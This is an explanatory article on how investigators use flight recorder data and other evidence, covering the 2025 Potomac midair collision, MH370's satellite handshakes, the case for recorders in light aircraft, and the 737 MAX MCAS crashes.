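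Readers can check some of these timings themselves. At the traffic alert, the aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart and closing at about 200 knots, so they should have met in 18.9 seconds, close to the actual 19.2 seconds. Two passages in the report mistakenly put the controller's first message 2 minutes 57 seconds before the collision. The report's clock times for the two events, 20:46:02 and 20:47:59, are 1 minute 57 seconds apart.

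### Finding the altimeter error

A barometric altimeter calculates height from air pressure, while a radio altimeter times radio waves reflected from the surface below. The NTSB had pressure, radio and satellite measurements of the jet's height. After corrections, all three generally agreed to within 20 feet.

The helicopter's recorder had a radio altitude and a parameter wrongly labelled barometric altitude, whose values assumed a standard sea-level pressure of 29.92 inches of mercury instead of the local 29.90. Correcting for this lowers each reading by about 20 feet. The corrected readings were about 100 feet below the radio altitude, and the labelling mistake can't explain this gap because the correction widens it.

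Several pieces of evidence showed that the radio altitude was right. When the two aircraft collided at 278 feet, their radio altitudes were within 10 feet of each other. Investigators also found part of the helicopter's tail rotor embedded in the underside of the jet. The corrected pressure readings were 80 to 100 feet too low at places of known elevation where the helicopter had taken off and landed earlier that evening.

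This still did not show what the pilots had seen. The recorder and the two cockpit altimeters measured the outside pressure separately, so the recorded value could have been wrong while the altimeters were right. The altimeters were too damaged to test. In the wreckage, one pointer stood near 650 feet and the other near 150, so investigators could not rely on the pointers either.

Investigators therefore examined three other Black Hawks of the same model from the same battalion. During a scheduled mission, the pilots wore chest cameras that filmed the altimeters on the right side of the instrument panel. Investigators compared the film with the data from each helicopter's recorder. All three barometric altimeters read too low, and the corrected pressure altitude in each recorder was a good guide to what the right-hand altimeter had displayed. The NTSB concluded that the accident crew had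 probably seen an altitude about 100 feet too low. This conclusion is uncertain because investigators inferred the error in the accident helicopter's altimeters from the behaviour of similar ones.

Test data from the Army and the manufacturer, Sikorsky, helped explain the error. A helicopter's rotor pushes air down and raises the pressure around the fuselage, which can make the altimeter read 80 feet too low in a hover. The effect shrinks as the helicopter speeds up, but the accident helicopter carried external fuel tanks, which increased the error.

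For the day of the camera test, the Army calculated how much error could build up at 100 knots in a helicopter that met every specification. It allowed 20 to 45 feet for the instrument, 50 feet for airflow around a helicopter with external tanks, and 36 feet for the warm weather, for a total of 106 to 131 feet. The weather correction should not apply to the accident, since temperature has little effect at such a low height. Without it, the total is 70 to 95 feet, still close to the difference on the accident flight.

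Brotak (2026) calls the helicopter's altimeter "faulty" in *Fatal Discrepancy*. The NTSB's finding is more troubling, because an altimeter that met its specifications could have misled the crew in the same way, and replacing it might not have helped. Brotak also reports that the errors in the test helicopters were 29 to 45 feet with the engines off and 80 to 100 feet with the rotors turning. Pilots checked their altimeters against the airfield's elevation before the rotors turned, so they would have missed most of the error.

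The error mattered because Army pilots learned to use the barometric altimeter to stay below the route's maximum altitude, as McKenny (2026) explained in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Their manual did not mention the extra error from external tanks. At a true height of 278 feet, an altimeter reading 100 feet low would have shown about 180 feet, just under the route's 200-foot limit.

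### Establishing which words the crew missed

The combined transcript has separate columns for the tower, the helicopter and the jet. If a word is on the tower recording but not on the helicopter's, the controller said it and the crew probably did not hear it.

Investigators found two important losses this way. The word "circling" was missing from the first message about the jet. Later, when the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit key for 0.8 seconds. A pilot can't receive on a radio while transmitting on it, so the crew heard the start and end of the message but missed "two five pass behind that", which contained the instruction.

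Investigators could identify the second loss without precisely aligning the recorders. The key press and the words around it were on the same helicopter recording, and investigators could compare those words with the tower's version. The missing keying data would have been a useful independent check. The NTSB recommended that the Army verify its helicopters' recorded data at least every 18 months.

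Separate groups transcribed the two CVRs, and the NTSB warned that they may have interpreted some words differently, so a difference between the transcripts is a reason to listen to the recordings again. The evidence that "circling" was missing from what the helicopter received is fairly strong, because many of the controller's other messages to it were also broken up and its pilots had complained about the reception.

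The recordings can't show what the crew would have done if they had heard every word. The NTSB said only that hearing "circling" might have helped the instructor pilot anticipate the jet's path. The instruction to pass behind came 17 seconds before impact, and the crew would still have had to find the right aircraft before they could comply.

### Testing warning systems that the aircraft lacked

The NTSB calculated from the two reconstructed flight paths that a traffic display using ADS-B, with spoken alerts, would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds. The equipment on board gave one warning, 19 seconds before impact.

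The helicopter crew carried tablets with a traffic app that could have produced an alert 48 seconds before impact. The app gives spoken alerts only above 250 feet, and the helicopter was 9 feet above that limit. That margin is smaller than the 20-foot spread in the jet's altitude measurements, so it is uncertain whether the app would have given a spoken alert. The crew would not have heard one anyway, because their helmets could not receive sound from the tablets.

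MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested systems that tell pilots to climb or descend. The jet had such a system, but it does not give these instructions close to the ground. The laboratory ran at least 100 simulations of each set-up, with different errors in the surveillance data, and counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Allowing the jet's type of system to give instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of coming that close by more than 65 percent, and a newer system with the same limit reduced it by more than 90 percent.

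Repeating the simulation with different errors makes the result less dependent on one estimated path. However, the laboratory assumed that pilots would follow every instruction within five seconds. The real crew were in a low turn close to the runway, so the true benefit might have been smaller.

### Findings that needed other evidence

The recordings established where the two aircraft flew, what the crews and controller said, and when the alerts sounded. They also showed that the jet's crew began to pull up only about a second before impact. But the first item in the NTSB's probable cause was the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and neither aircraft's recorder held information about why the FAA did so.

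Investigators compared charts of the route with the approach path and studied the tracks of other flights. Of 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 went above the maximum altitude at some point, so it was routine for helicopters to fly too high, as the accident recording showed this one had. The tracks also help explain why the crew might not have expected a jet from that direction, since only 5 to 7 percent of airliners landing towards the north in the previous year had used runway 33.

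Documents and interviews showed what the organisations knew. Tower staff had helped develop proposals to move Route 4 and mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, but the FAA had rejected these proposals. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) states that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters near the airport but did not analyse it sufficiently. The Army did not routinely analyse its helicopters' flight data, and its brigade safety manager told investigators that pilots had filed no reports of near misses in the area.

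Some findings needed both recordings and interviews. The NTSB used the recordings to count 29 transmissions between the controller and aircraft in the last two minutes, and up to 12 aircraft on his frequencies. The controller said in an interview that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He was handling both helicopters and airliners because a supervisor had combined two positions earlier that day. Investigators could not find out why, because the tower had stopped requiring supervisors in June 2024 to record the reason.

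The findings on oversight involve a judgement about what the FAA and the Army should have noticed, so they are easier to dispute than a recorded altitude. But investigators based them on years of documents and hundreds of flights, and identified hazards that would have remained if they had looked only at the two crews.

### What animations add to the data

Investigators often turn a reconstruction into an animation, which can make a complicated sequence easier to follow but can also make the data look more complete than it is. If an animator starts with one estimated position per second and produces 30 frames per second, software fills in 29 of every 30 frames. The animated aircraft then moves smoothly between the estimated positions, even though investigators don't know exactly how the real aircraft moved between them.

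Realistic scenery in a reconstruction adds details that no recorder measured. For the Potomac investigation, the NTSB laser-scanned cockpits of both aircraft types and used Microsoft Flight Simulator to recreate the pilots' views. The scans and flight paths gave good evidence of where each aircraft would have appeared in the other's windows, but much less evidence of how easy it would have been to see.

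The NTSB checked the images against photographs and video from night flights in March 2025. It reported that some landmarks were much too bright, some of the jet's lights were dim or missing, and some of the other aircraft approaching the airport were left out. It used filters to make the views through night vision goggles, which were only rough approximations. In the simulated view from the jet, the helicopter moved from a background of city lights to the dark river about ten seconds before impact. This change of background follows from the flight paths, but the images can't show how noticeable the helicopter was before or after it.

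An animation can also look smooth and realistic while repeating a sensor error. If an animator had taken the helicopter's height from the parameter labelled barometric altitude, the animation would have shown the helicopter passing about 100 feet below the jet. Animators can make such errors easier to spot by displaying the source of each value, marking the frames that software filled in, and drawing a range of possible positions around each aircraft. If two explanations fit the data, they can animate both.

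## Investigating when recorder data is missing

The Potomac investigators had recordings from both aircraft, but many investigators have none, usually because the rules did not require a recorder. Broadly, the United States requires an FDR only on aircraft with more than one turbine engine and at least ten passenger seats, which leaves out most private aircraft, most helicopters and many air taxis. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, described a similar gap when it began work on new rules. Operators could carry paying passengers in aeroplanes below 5,700 kilograms without a recorder, although European law has since 2010 required an investigation of almost every accident.

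In the United States, turbine-powered helicopters had no recording equipment in 86 percent of the 185 accidents that the NTSB investigated between 2005 and 2017, according to Aviation Today's *NTSB calls on OEMs to equip turbine helicopters with black boxes* (2020). The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* reports that, among turbine aircraft in private or charter service whose flight crew died in accidents between 2005 and 2020, 83 percent had no recording equipment. Investigators could not interview the pilots in those cases either.

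In August 2005, a Sikorsky S-76 helicopter flying from Tallinn to Helsinki crashed into the Baltic Sea, killing all 14 people on board. It carried an FDR because European rules required one on helicopters above 3,175 kilograms. This was the first investigation of a helicopter with an FDR that the NTSB had taken part in, and the agency wrote that without the data, investigators would have missed the fault that led to three urgent recommendations.

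These figures don't show how often investigators failed to find a cause. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the NTSB cited seven helicopter investigations between 2011 and 2017 in which missing data impeded its work. According to the magazine Flying, the NTSB also identified five accidents in which recorded data was critical. The NTSB was using these twelve cases to argue for recorders, so they can't give a success rate for investigations with or without recorded data.

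Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because aircraft with recorders differ from aircraft without them. Suppose every airliner has a recorder and no light aircraft does, and investigators explain 95 percent of airliner accidents and 80 percent of light-aircraft accidents. Recorders would appear to add 15 percentage points even if they made no difference. Airliner crashes get larger teams and more money, which would produce such a gap. Airliner crashes may also be harder to explain, which would hide a real benefit. A fairer comparison would be between helicopters of the same type doing the same work, with and without recorders, although operators who choose to fit recorders may also keep better maintenance records.

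The success rate of investigations also depends on what counts as finding a cause. The NTSB can give the probable cause of a crash as loss of control for undetermined reasons. Whether that counts as a success could affect the rate more than whether recorder data is available.

### What investigators use instead

Without a recorder, investigators rely on evidence that mostly exists for other purposes. EASA believes this usually takes longer and gives less complete and less accurate data. The figures below are typical and vary with the equipment and site.

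| Source | Typical precision | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | Speed at impact to within about 10 percent, if propeller marks are clear | The impact moves switches, levers and pointers |
| Memory in engine controls and displays | Often one set of readings a second; some faults have no clock time | The last seconds are missing |
| Phones and tablets | Position to about 5 metres under open sky | Height is less accurate, and a loose device moves on its own |
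| ADS-B | Position to tens of metres, about twice a second; altitude in 25-foot steps | Ground stations lose low aircraft behind hills |
| Radar | One position every 5 to 12 seconds, to a few hundred metres at long range | Sharp turns disappear between sweeps |
| Security cameras | Roughly 10 to 30 frames a second | The clock is wrong, or the distance to the aircraft is unknown |
| Witnesses | Broad order of events | Poor estimates of speed, height and time |

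Wreckage best shows the state of the aircraft at impact. A propeller turning under power cuts a row of slashes in the ground, and their spacing gives the aircraft's speed if the propeller's rotation rate is known. Three blades at 2,400 revolutions a minute make 120 cuts a second, so slashes half a metre apart mean 60 metres a second, or 117 knots. At 2,200 revolutions a minute, the same spacing would mean 55 metres a second. Cockpit instruments are less reliable. The pointers on the two Black Hawk altimeters stopped 500 feet apart.

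In a modern light aircraft, the closest substitute for an FDR is often the non-volatile memory in the displays, which may store airspeed, attitude and engine readings. Many units save data in batches, so a power cut can erase the latest readings, which investigators most want. An engine control may store only a fault code and a few readings from the moment of the fault. A code for low fuel pressure, for example, does not show whether the tank was empty or a valve was closed.

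A phone or tablet running a navigation app may have recorded the whole route. Its motion sensor data is harder to interpret, because a phone sliding off a seat can produce readings similar to those of an aircraft pitching down.

ADS-B data shows an aircraft's path well but is poor at measuring sudden climbs and descents. Rounding altitude to 25-foot steps can make the difference between two readings wrong by up to 25 feet. If the readings are one second apart, the calculated rate of descent can be wrong by 1,500 feet a minute, compared with 150 if they are ten seconds apart. The altitude also comes from the aircraft's own pressure sensor, so a fault in the sensor affects the ADS-B data too. Radar measures direction less accurately than distance, and an error of 0.1 degrees at 50 nautical miles moves the plotted position sideways by about 160 metres. Neither source records what the pilots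 did with the controls. ADS-B can also fail together with the recorders, as it did on Jeju Air flight 2216.

Investigators can calculate an aircraft's speed from security camera footage by counting frames, but only if they know how far the aircraft was from the camera. Suppose it crosses the gap between two poles 60 metres apart in 15 frames, at 15 frames a second. It was flying at 60 metres a second if it was as far from the camera as the poles, but at 120 metres a second if it was twice as far away. To find the distance, investigators need a second camera or an ADS-B track.

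Witnesses may notice smoke, a falling part or a change in engine noise that no sensor recorded, but they are much less reliable about how the aircraft moved. After American Airlines flight 587 crashed, 18 percent of the witnesses told the NTSB that the aircraft had been turning right, and another 18 percent said left. Even a careful witness can get the order of events wrong, because sound takes time to arrive. Someone a kilometre away hears an engine stop about three seconds late, so if the aircraft dived one second after the engine failed, the witness would see the dive before hearing the engine stop.

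### Malaysia Airlines flight 370

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 (MH370) carried both recorders, but nobody has found them. The Boeing 777 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. The last radio call came about 38 minutes later, and the transponder, which replies to civilian radar, stopped within two minutes of that call. Military radar tracked the aircraft back across Malaysia to the northern tip of Sumatra and lost it there at 18:22 UTC.

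The aircraft's satellite terminal kept communicating for almost six more hours. When the terminal had sent nothing for an hour, a ground station in Perth checked whether it was still connected, and the terminal sent a short reply. The station recorded seven exchanges, or handshakes, between 18:25 and 00:19, including two that the aircraft started. Its check at 01:16 got no reply. The replies did not contain a position, but the station logged each one's arrival time and frequency. The satellite operator, Inmarsat, had added the timing log after the loss of Air France flight 447.

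**From delay to ring.** A message went from Perth to the satellite and on to the aircraft, and the reply came back the same way. Ashton, Shuster Bruce and colleagues (2014), in *The Search for MH370*, describe how Inmarsat's engineers turned this delay into a distance:

satellite to aircraft = speed of light × (logged delay − bias) / 2 − satellite to Perth

The bias corrects for fixed delays in the system. The engineers calculated it from 17 messages sent before take-off, when the aircraft's position was known, and got −495,679 microseconds. For the last handshake, the logged delay was 18,400 microseconds after a correction for the type of message. Subtracting the negative bias gives 514,079 microseconds, about half a second, in which light travels 154,120 kilometres. Half of that, 77,060 kilometres, is the one-way distance from Perth through the satellite to the aircraft. The satellite was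 about 39,200 kilometres from Perth, so it was about 37,900 kilometres from the aircraft.

All the points on the Earth's surface at that distance form a ring around the spot directly below the satellite. The aircraft's speed and fuel rule out most of the ring and leave an arc. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search, and its *MH370 Burst Timing Offset (BTO) Characteristics* (2014) puts the timing error at no more than 50 microseconds, with 99 percent confidence. An error of 50 microseconds moves the ring by about 10 kilometres on the ground. The delay does not show where on the arc the aircraft was, and the rings fit routes north towards Kazakhstan as well as south into the Indian Ocean.

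A signal's frequency rises as the sender and receiver approach each other and falls as they move apart (the Doppler effect). The aircraft's terminal corrected for the aircraft's movement but assumed that the satellite stood still above the equator. The satellite drifted north and south each day, so each message arrived slightly off frequency, by an amount that depended on the aircraft's position, direction and speed. Without that drift, a northern route and its mirror image in the south would have produced the same frequencies. The logged frequencies fitted the southern route much better.

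One frequency still fits many combinations of speed and direction, so analysts generated thousands of routes that crossed the rings at the right times, calculated the frequencies each would have produced, and ranked the routes by how well they matched. They also had to correct for equipment errors. The satellite had cooled in the Earth's shadow during the flight, which shifted its frequency. The Perth receiver could not handle a station south of the equator, so engineers had set it up as if it were in the north.

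When Ashton and colleagues tested the method on a flight to Amsterdam, the calculated frequencies were within 7 hertz of the measured ones. For a single message, a 7 hertz error corresponds to 28 degrees of heading or 9 degrees of latitude, about 1,000 kilometres. Using several messages reduces this uncertainty, but an error common to all of them does not average out. ATSB (2015) found that a 1 hertz error in the fixed part of the frequency moved the end of the route about 100 kilometres along the last arc. The signals therefore located the aircraft far more precisely across the arc than along it.

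MH370 started its final satellite handshake at 00:19, most likely because its terminal had lost power and regained it. The time fits the engines running out of fuel and the auxiliary power unit starting up. *MH370 Burst Frequency Offset Analysis and Implications on Descent Rate at End-of-Flight* (Holland, 2017) uses the frequencies of the last two messages to estimate how fast the aircraft was descending. In level flight, the offset from the expected frequency should have been at least 260 hertz. The ground station logged 182 hertz and then, eight seconds later, −2. Each 100 feet a minute of descent lowers the offset by about 1.7 hertz, so the simplest estimates are 4,600 and 15,400 feet a minute. After allowing for errors, the paper puts the first rate between 2,900 and 14,800 feet a minute and the second between 13,800 and 25,300.

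Ashton and colleagues had thought it best to discard the second reading, because frequencies are unreliable just after a terminal logs on. Holland examined seven earlier log-ons by the same aircraft and found that the frequency started too high and then fell as the terminal warmed up. Correcting for this makes the estimated descent steeper, so the case for a rapid fall is fairly strong, although six of the seven log-ons were on the ground.

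### Why the signals gave a search area and no cause

The ATSB could initially search about 60,000 square kilometres, so widening the search area across the arc meant shortening it along the arc. The width needed depended on what the aircraft did after the engines stopped.

| Assumption | Width across the arc (nautical miles) | Length along the arc (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible glide, in either direction | 250 | 70 |
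| Glide to extend the range, without turning back | 85 | 206 |
| Nobody controls the aircraft | 60 | 292 |
| Nobody controls it, and it keeps moving roughly along its track | 50 | 350 |

The ATSB proposed the last option. It stressed that it had assumed an uncontrolled descent only to keep the search to a practical size, and that the accident investigators need not do the same. The original search area is therefore not evidence that nobody was flying the aircraft, because the ATSB had assumed this when it defined the area.

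The signals do not show who turned the aircraft or why its transponder stopped, because a technical failure and a deliberate act could both have led to the same delays and frequencies. The terminal had lost and regained power before the 18:25 handshake. The ATSB thought that someone might have switched the electrical system by hand, but a log-on looks the same whether a person or a fault interrupted the power. Malay Mail (2018) reported that Malaysia's investigators concluded in July 2018 that they could not determine the cause. Without the wreckage and recorder data, they could neither identify a plausible failure nor rule one out, and they did not exclude intervention by a third party.

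Even the recorders might not establish what happened. The FDR should hold data from the whole flight if its memory has survived. The CVR kept only the last two hours of sound, and the aircraft flew for about seven hours after the last radio call, so the CVR probably recorded over the audio from the turn unless it lost power early.

The first search ended in January 2017, after 1,046 days. Sonar had covered more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed and found four shipwrecks but not the aircraft, according to the ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017). Debris from the aircraft had washed up on Indian Ocean islands and in east Africa, and its condition showed that nobody had configured the aircraft for a landing on water. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched further north in 2018 but didn't find the wreck either. Its search brought the total area covered to nearly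 200,000 square kilometres, according to the ATSB's *MH370 search overview*.

Malaysia hired Ocean Infinity again in 2025 to search a new area of 15,000 square kilometres, and will pay it $70 million only if it finds wreckage. The company still had about 7,429 square kilometres left to search when it moved its ships to other contracts, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). It resumed the search on 6 December 2026 and plans 60 days of intermittent work, ABC News' *Malaysia resumes search for MH370 airliner missing for 12 years* (2026) reported. The contract runs until 30 June 2027.

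If the resumed search for MH370 also fails, the wreck may still lie in an area that ships have already covered. Richard Godfrey, an independent researcher, pointed out that steep terrain and gaps in the sonar can hide wreckage (Edwards, 2026, *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes*).

### Lightweight recorders

For small aircraft, the practical option is a lightweight flight recorder, which may store flight data, cockpit sound, images or messages sent over a data link. EASA notes that these recorders usually meet less demanding crash-protection standards than airliner recorders, so they can be lighter. They may therefore fail in a severe crash that an airliner's recorder would survive.

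A cockpit camera is especially useful in an older aircraft, because it can film the whole instrument panel without new wiring for each parameter. It also shows what the instruments displayed to the pilot, which an FDR may not record. But investigators have to read needles and numbers from the images, and glare or the pilot's arm may hide them.

The NTSB wants regulators to require crash-resistant recorders on newly built turbine aircraft, including private and charter aircraft, and on existing turbine aircraft that have neither an FDR nor a CVR. It also wants image recorders in helicopters. It has called for cockpit image recorders for 20 years, but the FAA does not require them even in airliners. Since 2005, the FAA has encouraged helicopter operators to install recorders voluntarily. The NTSB considers this ineffective, given the 86 percent of accidents without a recorder. In 2020, it asked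 manufacturers directly to fit recorders to new helicopters and offer them for existing ones.

The main obstacle to a US mandate is the FAA's cost-benefit analysis for major rules. The cost of recorders is easy to calculate, but their benefit is harder to estimate because it comes from preventing later accidents. Suppose recorders cost $10,000 each and 10,000 aircraft need one, for a total of $100 million. US transport agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented only eight deaths. But the FAA would need some evidence that recorder data would prevent them, and much of that evidence is missing because the aircraft have no recorders.

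Opponents of a mandate can reply that many light-aircraft accidents have familiar causes, such as running out of fuel or flying into cloud without the necessary training. If wreckage and weather reports are enough to explain these accidents, owners might save more lives by spending the same money on terrain warnings or training. This reasoning is good for simple accidents, but it does not apply to a hidden mechanical fault like the one on the S-76.

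The ATSB's *Fitment of recording devices in light aircraft* argued that the lack of recorders had probably left safety issues unidentified and passengers exposed to them. Australia's regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, replied in October 2020 that no airworthiness standard required recorders in these aircraft and that requiring them would need a change in the law. It added that operators could already install recorders voluntarily.

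In Europe, EASA went further and proposed recorders for newly built turbine aircraft above 2,250 kilograms and for others with more than nine passenger seats. Seven investigation authorities had made 12 recommendations for recorders in light aircraft, and ICAO had introduced new standards, according to EASA's *In-flight recording for light aircraft* (2017). The proposed recorders would have to start automatically, keep at least ten hours of data or images, and capture enough to determine the flight path and speed, according to AIN's *EASA Proposes Requirement For Recorders on Light Aircraft* (2017). The proposal also limited the use of cockpit sound and images to protect crews' privacy.

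EASA used past accidents to decide what the rule should cover. According to EASA, including commercial work other than carrying passengers or freight, such as crop spraying, would have raised the number of past accidents covered from 7 to 22 for aeroplanes and from 5 to 14 for helicopters. EASA kept this work in the rule, which the EU adopted in 2019 for new aircraft from September 2022. The rule does not cover older aircraft or most small private ones. EASA's *Flight Recorders on Small Rotorcraft* (2019) addressed the makers, owners and operators of small helicopters that still did not have to carry a recorder.

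## Finding failures of sensors and automation in the data

Even a complete recording can mislead investigators when a sensor or a computer has gone wrong. An FDR stores a sensor's readings, which may be false. It usually stores the commands a computer sent but not the calculations behind them. It also stores the order of events, which alone does not show that one caused another. Investigators encountered these limits in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the loss of Air France flight 447, and the 2025 crash of UPS flight 2976.

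### The 737 MAX recordings

Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX 8, crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

Both aircraft had MCAS, software that Boeing had added to the MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. At low speed, a full activation could turn the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which took about nine seconds. If a pilot turned the stabiliser back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped but could start again after five seconds. The aircraft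 had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

On Lion Air flight 610, the FDR recorded a left angle-of-attack reading about 21 degrees higher than the right, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the preliminary report by Indonesia's investigation agency. As the aircraft left the ground, the left control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. After the crew retracted the flaps, the FDR recorded automatic nose-down trim more than 20 times, with the crew trimming nose-up in between. The automatic trim stopped for a while when the crew extended the flaps again, as expected of MCAS.

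Near the end, the crew's nose-up inputs became shorter and the stabiliser moved further nose-down. The pull needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds (about 45 kilograms). Investigators knew this because the FDR also recorded control forces, which the NTSB had asked for after the 737 rudder accidents of the 1990s.

Two sensors that disagree don't show which one is wrong, but other parameters can. With the wings level and the air still, the relationship is:

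angle of attack = pitch − flight path angle

An aircraft flying level at 250 knots with its nose 5 degrees up has a true angle of attack of 5 degrees. If a sensor reading of 26 degrees were correct, the aircraft would be descending at an angle of 21 degrees, or about 9,000 feet a minute, and the altimeter would show the descent. MCAS did not make this check or compare the two angle-of-attack sensors, although the aircraft already measured everything needed for both.

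On flight 302, the left angle-of-attack reading reached 74.5 degrees less than a second after it went wrong, while the right stayed at or below 15.3 degrees. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) says that the left control column then shook until near the end of the flight. The left airspeed and altitude readings also differed from those on the right, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct their pressure measurements. One bad input could therefore have misled an analyst who treated the abnormal angle, airspeed and altitude readings as three separate faults, or as three sensors detecting a real problem outside the aircraft.

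The data from flight 610 showed a constant difference of 21 degrees, which suggests a badly calibrated sensor. KNKT concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, which mechanics had installed the day before the flight. On flight 302 the error appeared as a sudden jump, which suggests damage or an electrical fault, and investigators disagreed over which it was. Ethiopia's final report blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this.

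The recorded angle alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since it was false under both, but analysts can check how it changed afterwards. A sensor that has lost its vane still has the counterweight that balanced it, so its reading should respond to the aircraft's vertical acceleration instead of the airflow.

### Commands, movements and switches

The table shows the trim on flight 302. One unit is one degree of stabiliser movement, and lower numbers push the nose further down.

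| Time (UTC) | Event in the flight data | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left and right angle-of-attack readings diverge | |
| 05:40:00 | Automatic nose-down trim for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Crew trim nose-up | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Automatic nose-down trim | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Crew trim nose-up | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | Automatic nose-down command | No movement |
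| 05:43:11 | Crew trim nose-up twice, briefly | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Automatic nose-down trim for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | |

In total, the automatic commands moved the stabiliser 5.8 units nose-down and the crew's electric trim moved it 2.4 units nose-up. The first automatic movement, 2.5 units in nine seconds, matches the rate and limit of MCAS almost exactly.

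That match mattered because the FDR recorded only that an automatic trim command had occurred, and another function, which adjusts the trim as the aircraft's speed changes, used the same motor. Investigators attributed the commands to MCAS from their size, the five-second pauses and the false angle of attack. This inference is very strong, but it depended on Boeing explaining how the software worked. Without that explanation, the recording would have shown a motor turning the stabiliser for no apparent reason.

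At 05:40:41, a computer ordered nose-down trim but the stabiliser didn't move, most likely because the crew had just switched off the trim motor. The CVR supports this, since the first officer had called for the cutout switches six seconds earlier. At 05:43:11, the stabiliser responded to the crew's electric trim again, so somebody had probably switched the motor back on. Investigators inferred both switch positions from the recorded commands and movements. If the FDR had stored only the commands, it would have looked as if the stabiliser had moved nose-down a third time.

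### How two similar flights led to a grounding

Regulators grounded the MAX before anyone had read flight 302's recorders. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* (2023) notes that people quickly saw many similarities to the crash of flight 610. Both aircraft were new, both crews had trouble controlling them soon after take-off, and the accidents were less than five months apart.

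China grounded the type on 11 March, the day after the second crash. The FAA at first let the aircraft keep flying because it had no data linking the accidents. By 13 March, analysts had refined the ADS-B messages that satellites had received from flight 302, and these showed its climb rate rising and falling much as flight 610's had. Searchers had also found the jackscrew, a long screw that turns the stabiliser, in a position that would have pushed the nose down. The FAA grounded the aircraft that day, citing the flight path and the wreckage, but said only that the accidents might share a cause.

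The caution was right, since a crew fighting some other fault might also have climbed and descended erratically. But regulators needed much less evidence to ground the aircraft than to explain the crashes, because a mistaken grounding would lose airlines money for a few weeks, while waiting might allow a third crash. The BEA read out the Ethiopian recorders in Paris over the following days. The FDR data strengthened the link between the crashes by showing a false reading from the left sensor followed by repeated nose-down trim.

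The FDR from flight 610 had already shown the faulty reading and the trim, and in November 2018 Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published a year later, estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Even with this estimate and the recorded data, the FAA still relied on pilots to contain the danger.

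### Why Boeing designed MCAS that way

Neither recorder could show why one faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, or why the FAA had approved this. Investigators had to get the answers from design documents, emails and testimony.

Boeing designed the first version of MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the vertical acceleration were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition. A single false sensor reading could then trigger a much larger movement. Some of the FAA staff who assessed the system did not know about the change.

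Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it within seconds. But the House committee found Boeing documents showing that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing also kept MCAS out of the manuals that pilots received before the Lion Air crash.

KNKT's final report on flight 610, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), drew on this kind of evidence. It attributed the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for a system the crew had not been told about. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the report listed nine contributing factors, including assumptions about pilots, reliance on one sensor and the sensor's faulty repair.

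The faulty sensor made the crash possible, but the previous day's flight shows that it did not make a crash inevitable. The same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same 21-degree error, and the FDR recorded the same automatic trim. That crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the trim motor and landed safely. They did not fully report what had happened, and mechanics did not fix the fault. The outcome differed the next day partly because of how the crew responded and partly because of what they could learn from the maintenance record.

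Investigators of flight 302 disagreed on the cause despite having the same recordings. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that repeated nose-down inputs had made the dive unrecoverable, and they blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but wanted the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust listed too, as AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* reported. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB and the BEA accused Ethiopia of ignoring or suppressing information from both recorders.

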